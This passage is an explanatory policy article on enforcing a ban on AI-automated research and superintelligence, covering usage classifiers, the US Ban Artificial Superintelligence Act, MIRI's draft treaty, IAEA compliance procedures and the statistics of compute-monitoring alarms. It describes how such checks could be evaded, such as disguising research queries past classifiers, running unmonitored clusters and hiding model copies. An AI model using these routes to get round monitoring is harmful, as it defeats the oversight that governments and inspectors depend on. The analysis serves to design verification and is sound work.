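AI companies already use classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and prohibited kinds, to stop customers misusing their models. Scher thinks adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but proving to an outsider that the classifier covered everything would be very hard. Users could disguise a research question as something harmless. Because inference needs relatively few chips, a few unmonitored clusters might be enough to defeat the check.

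Another option is to let monitored chips run only models on an approved list. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record. Governments could also prevent anyone from building a model that can do AI research. Scher's example is to limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of research skill. But testers can't currently prove that a model lacks an ability, since it may do better with further training or better instructions.

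Such a rule comes too late for models that already have the ability. In 2025 Scher and colleagues argued for acting before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI development, because afterwards governments would need more invasive controls on inference too. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is evidence that such a model is close, if it does not already exist.

Inspectors could watch an automated researcher at a declared company more closely than any human scientist, because recording everything an AI system reads and writes raises far fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person. Hinton and his co-authors propose placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring reports on how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, how the company divides its research spending and how far it relies on AI for important research decisions. An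 auditor could check the reported amount of AI research against the logs, but would need a common definition of what counts as automated, because each company currently chooses its own.

### How the American bill would check compliance

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make a new Department of Artificial Intelligence responsible for checking compliance. The department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities at all stages of their life, supervise the removal of those capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Developers would also need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, the Los Angeles Times reports.

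In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar do not mention inspections, audits or whistleblowers. Monitoring at all stages would presumably require some access to developers' premises and computers, but a department that waited for companies to submit their models would not learn about any they hid.

Because the bill bans possessing a system with a "precursor" trait, an inspector who found one on a company's computers would not have to work out who built it or when. Compliance would depend on what the system can do, which an outside evaluator can try to measure.

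Deciding what counts as a precursor is harder. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. If a model does 26 per cent of a company's research, one inspector might decide that it has this capacity, while another might wait until it could do all of the research. A company that expected the first reading would have good reason to stop publishing the percentage.

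Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI in repeated rounds. When asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the original bill, but Reason points out that that bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." These penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a prosecutor would not always have to prove that an executive meant to break the law. That would make it riskier for managers to avoid finding out what their researchers were doing. It might also make honest researchers afraid to report a mistake, unless the department offered leniency to those who came forward.

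### Surveillance, lawful research and the misuse of power

Several of the 28 mechanisms would be intrusive in any country. Researchers at high-risk organisations might have monitoring software on their work computers and have to leave their phones outside a sealed office. Undercover agents might offer them illegal jobs to see who accepts. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For instance, a government could label a critic a high-risk researcher to read the critic's messages.

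His main safeguard is to let software do the routine checking and bring in people only when it finds something. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, and would limit the checks to large-scale computing. That limit works for a cap on training, because only a few companies own thousands of chips, but not for a research ban that has to cover people with eight chips. Whistleblower programmes are the least invasive alternative, since they collect information only from people who choose to give it.

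Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* makes a related objection to the American bill, that a cabinet department empowered to decide which AI systems may proceed could become politicised. Scher and colleagues address the same worry about their treaty, arguing that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk. They add that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. The first argument applies better to an international inspectorate than to a department whose head answers to one president. The second will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

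A ban would also hamper lawful research, because the line between lawful and banned work is hard to draw. Suppose a hospital's engineers find a way to halve the computing needed to train a model that reads X-rays. The MIRI draft is meant to protect such applications, but the same method might also reduce the computing needed to train a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the damage to other fields negligible, but accept that restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad. Scher concedes that even well-meaning officials could apply them badly.

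Pre-registration would let the engineers ask whether their work was allowed before they started, and a published list of approved methods would tell them which ones they could use. But such a list would reverse the usual rule in science, because any new method that might matter to general-purpose AI would be banned until an official approved it. The engineers would also have to recognise that their trick might matter to general-purpose AI, and they may have had no reason to consider that.

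## From findings to a judgement of compliance

Suppose the hospital's engineers use their method in an approved training run, and an inspector notices that the method isn't on the permitted list. The inspector has found an anomaly, a fact that the declarations don't explain, but somebody still has to decide whether the hospital broke the ban. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors first ask for an explanation, and if it doesn't satisfy them, they ask for more access. A political body can then make a formal finding against the state and refer the case to another body that can impose penalties.

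### The nuclear route from inspector to Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-nation Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy this at once and reports it to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* says that the agency's staff make a technical assessment and the Board decides whether the findings amount to non-compliance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the statute uses "shall" throughout, so in theory the process is automatic.

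The IAEA's statute leaves the Board to decide how much proof it needs. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still have no agreed definitions, although the agency had already reported six states (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria). Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, so the model safeguards agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". Carlson argues that the Board can't treat its own ignorance as proof. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, which means diversion has to be more likely than not. The agency must also seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

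Iran's case went through every step from findings to judgement. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and asked where they came from. According to the IAEA Board resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stock or kept it outside safeguards. Iran maintained that it had declared everything. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions telling Iran to cooperate, and on 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance.

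The Board then waited 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council. The statute requires a report but sets no deadline. In a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments recount that the Board gave Iran more time at one meeting after another, and say this patience did not improve Iran's cooperation. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

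Once the case reached New York, Security Council members disagreed about whether to discuss it at all. In October they voted 11 to 2 to adopt the agenda for a session on Iran, with Russia and China opposed, Yeni Şafak reports. The United Nations' *Non-proliferation* records China's position that the Council finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when its resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal expired in October 2025. Russia and China couldn't veto the procedural vote, but they can veto sanctions. The IAEA's process can therefore produce a finding that most governments accept and still lead to no penalty.

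### When the accuser is also the judge

A government can avoid all these votes by publishing its own verdict. American law requires the State Department to report every year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping arms control agreements. The department can use secret intelligence, and no rival can block its conclusions. But it is judging its own government and that government's rivals, and outsiders often can't see the evidence.

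In July 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had the right to inspect the other's sites, and the United States did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. NATO's members jointly endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia never accepted the finding, and no neutral body ruled on it.

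Members of the IAEA's Board also vote with their alliances in mind, but they start from a technical report by people who work for none of them. A government with no satellites or spies of its own can read that report and form a view. If the report came from the accusing country instead, that government would mostly have to decide how far to trust the accuser.

### Refusing access as a breach

If refusal carried no penalty, a violator could stop the whole process by keeping inspectors out. Safeguards agreements deal with this by making cooperation a duty in itself. Carlson explains that a state can be in non-compliance solely because it refuses to cooperate. The IAEA Board's 2025 finding against Iran was of this kind. The resolution cites Iran's failure since 2019 to give full and timely cooperation over undeclared material, so the Board did not have to decide whether Iran wanted a bomb.

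A refusal is also much easier to prove than a secret programme, because the evidence is a dated request and a dated reply. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, or could presume that a party which refuses is hiding a substantive violation. The presumption is much riskier, because its accuracy depends on what reasons honest parties might have for refusing.

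Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of being a violator, and 80 per cent of violators would refuse access. If only 5 per cent of compliers would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to 80 per cent. But if the state is being bombed and 60 per cent of compliers would refuse, a refusal raises it only to 25 per cent. The procedural breach is equally clear in both cases, though a fair judge might excuse it in wartime.

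Iran makes this argument about its bombed plants. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said air strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. A deputy foreign minister accused the attackers of using a disruption they had caused as a pretext. The argument is reasonable for access since June 2025, but it doesn't answer the original finding, which covered the six years before the war. The Board made the two disputes much easier to confuse by waiting until September 2026 to report that finding.

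Penalties for refusal can also tempt a rival to request access to a site it knows the other side can't open, such as a code-breaking centre, and then denounce the refusal. Managed access reduces this temptation. Letting the inspectorate choose the sites also helps, since the inspectorate gains nothing from a refusal.

### What an alarm proves

An AI agreement would probably produce far more anomalies than nuclear safeguards do, because instruments would be watching computers all day. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 clusters of AI chips and one of them is cheating. Their test catches 87 per cent of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, roughly the figures from the simulated power-meter study. In one round of testing, the expected numbers are:

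*genuine flags: 1 × 0.87 = 0.87*

*false flags: 999 × 0.001 ≈ 1.00*

*share of flags that are genuine: 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 1.00) ≈ 47%*

A flagged cluster is therefore slightly more likely to be compliant than in violation, even though the test wrongly flags only one compliant cluster in 1,000. The flag still raises the chance of a violation from 0.1 per cent to 47 per cent. That is a strong reason to inspect, but it doesn't justify a finding of violation because it falls just short of the balance of probabilities.

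The result also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody will know. If ten of the 1,000 clusters were cheating, about 90 per cent of flags would be genuine. If one cluster in 10,000 were cheating, only 8 per cent of flags would be genuine.

Inspectors can learn much more by applying a second test to the flagged cluster. Suppose they re-run a sample of its declared work, and this catches 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest clusters. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a violation changes as follows:

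| Evidence about one cluster | Chance that it is cheating |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.1% |
| Power meter flags it | 47% |
| Power meter flags it, and an independent second test does too | 99% |
| Power meter flags it, but an independent second test finds nothing | 15% |
| Both tests flag it, but the second would also flag half of the honest clusters that set off the meter | 58% |

The last row shows why it matters that the tests are independent. An honest operator might run an unusual but lawful program that both tests flag as training, and then the second flag adds little evidence of a violation. Two instruments that both measure electricity are more likely to share this error than a power meter and an interview with an engineer.

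Requiring both tests to flag a cluster would catch only about 70 per cent of violations, since 80 per cent of 87 per cent is 69.6 per cent. If the second result is clean, the chance of cheating is still 15 per cent, which is 150 times the chance before any test, so inspectors would have good reason to keep watching the cluster.

Daily testing would also change the workload. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per cluster per day, the 999 honest clusters would set off about 365 false alarms a year, or about one a day. An inspectorate could probably handle that many enquiries, but governments could not treat every alarm as a diplomatic crisis.

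### What to do while the answer is uncertain

Baker and colleagues rank five responses to an ambiguous finding by severity. The mildest is to ask for clarification. They cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle misunderstandings promptly and preserve the agreement. An operator might explain a flag in an afternoon by showing that a customer had rented the chips to simulate the weather.

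If the explanation is unconvincing, inspectors can concentrate on the suspicious site, where they might check ten times as many jobs, interview more staff or run new tests. Doing this at every site would cost too much. The extra checks are also a nuisance for the operator, which gives honest operators a reason to keep good records. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant remeasure its whole inventory.

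In a serious case, the two sides could move on to more intrusive checks. They could let a compliance test reveal more than a pass or a fail, and let more people examine the declared work directly, starting with the developer's own employees and, as a last step, letting the inspectors read the code. That would give up the confidentiality that the rest of the system is built to protect, so a developer might refuse, and governments would need to agree in advance what happens if it does.

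In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a one-day pause at a site with 10,000 H100s would waste about $480,000 of computing. That cost is acceptable after a 99 per cent finding but hard to justify after every false alarm. A pause also can't stop work on chips that inspectors don't know about.

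The last option is a partial penalty, or a full penalty imposed with some probability. It is meant to stop a party from committing many small violations, each too doubtful to punish. If a party were responsible for five unrelated incidents, each 47 per cent likely to be a real violation, there would be only a 4 per cent chance that all five were innocent. This calculation assumes that the incidents are unrelated, but one odd but lawful program could cause all five alarms. Judges would therefore need to rule out a common cause before combining the probabilities. Otherwise they could punish an honest party five times for the same misunderstanding.

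### Whether the verdict comes in time

A correct verdict is of little use if it comes after the violator has finished the banned work. This problem is worse for AI than for most weapons, because a developer can copy a finished model onto a disk and hide it, and seizing the chips afterwards would not recover the copy.

During the 15 months the Board took to report Iran, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could have reached the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty nearly four times. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets much shorter deadlines. An accused party would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a reply. If the explanation did not resolve the concern, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within another 24 hours.

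If the accused used all of that time and the Council decided instantly, inspectors would arrive after six days. They could interrupt a run on 1,000 H100s, which would take about 12 days to reach the limit, but a run on 10,000 H100s would reach it in 28 hours, long before they arrived. Scher and colleagues accept that even five days may be too long.

Inspectors can shorten the delay before an alarm, but Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks several times faster costs several times as much. They also note that speed has limited value beyond a certain point. If governments need a week to discuss an alarm, receiving it three hours earlier helps little.

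For declared work, the draft mostly avoids the problem, because a slow decision would delay the developer instead of helping a violator. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP before it began, and either side could withhold approval. Operators of hidden clusters would never ask for approval, so the rule makes finding those clusters early even more important.

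Under the draft, a member with "credible evidence" that someone is about to develop superintelligence could also use the last resort, an attack on the suspected violator's chips, without waiting for a verdict. The Council would review the attack later. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines would persuade members to wait for a ruling. But a member that attacked first would be judging and enforcing its own accusation, and a false alarm could start a war. A pause that inspectors can confirm would be a far safer way to gain time, if the accused agreed to one.

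### Who should inspect and judge

Governments have usually inspected each other directly when only two of them were involved. *Who Watches?*, a study for the Alva Myrdal Centre by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties carried out 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, the parties carried out 53 per cent of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty 26 per cent, and outside organisations 21 per cent.

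International bodies ran only 21 per cent of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that provided for challenges to a suspected violator. On those figures, more than two-fifths of the international bodies' mechanisms provided for challenges, compared with about one in twenty of those the parties ran. International inspectors also tended to get access to wider areas, whereas parties inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items.

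Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties distrust each other. That is plausible, but they counted treaty provisions without assessing whether anyone used them or how well they worked. They recommend starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, and building an international inspectorate over a longer period.

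| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who judges | How the accused can avoid a verdict or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National compliance report | The accuser's intelligence agencies | The accuser | Ignore it |
| Bilateral treaty, such as the INF | Each side inspects the other | Each side for itself | Deny the charge or leave the treaty |
| IAEA | The agency's staff | The Board, by vote | Rely on an ally's veto in the Security Council |
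| MIRI's draft treaty | A technical body, with American and Chinese teams | The United States and China, by consensus | Veto the finding, if it is one of those two |

Bilateral teams suit an agreement between the United States and China in some ways. Both countries have the experts and intelligence agencies needed, and each has a reason to treat the other's inspectors decently because its own could be treated the same way. But other countries would have to trust the two governments' results, and no third party could settle a disagreement between the two.

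An international body can reassure everyone else, although it won't escape accusations of bias. Najafi said the Board's resolution had ruined confidence in the IAEA's "independence, impartiality and credibility", The Times of Israel reports. Israel's first strikes came the day after the June 2025 finding, and Iran has accused the agency of complicity in the attacks. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has replied that "no one can believe" one of its reports would trigger military action, according to The National (2025). Whether or not Grossi is right, governments will find it harder to admit inspectors if they think an attack might follow a critical report.

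The MIRI draft combines the two models. Its technical body would collect declarations and test results and pass everything to the United States and China, each of which would also run its own verification effort. The draft models this on the INF and START treaties, and argues that neither power would trust an agreement it couldn't check for itself. But each power's veto covers findings as well as inspections, so the Council could never rule against either power without that power's consent. A smaller member, by contrast, could be accused by one of the two powers that would judge it.

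China and the United States are unlikely to give up their vetoes, but they could still let the technical body report its findings to all members before the Council votes. This would bring Scher and colleagues' draft closer to the IAEA's separation of technical assessment from political judgement. Either country could still block a penalty, but other governments would have seen the evidence. As written, the draft lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions too, so either country might be able to stop a damaging report from reaching other governments.
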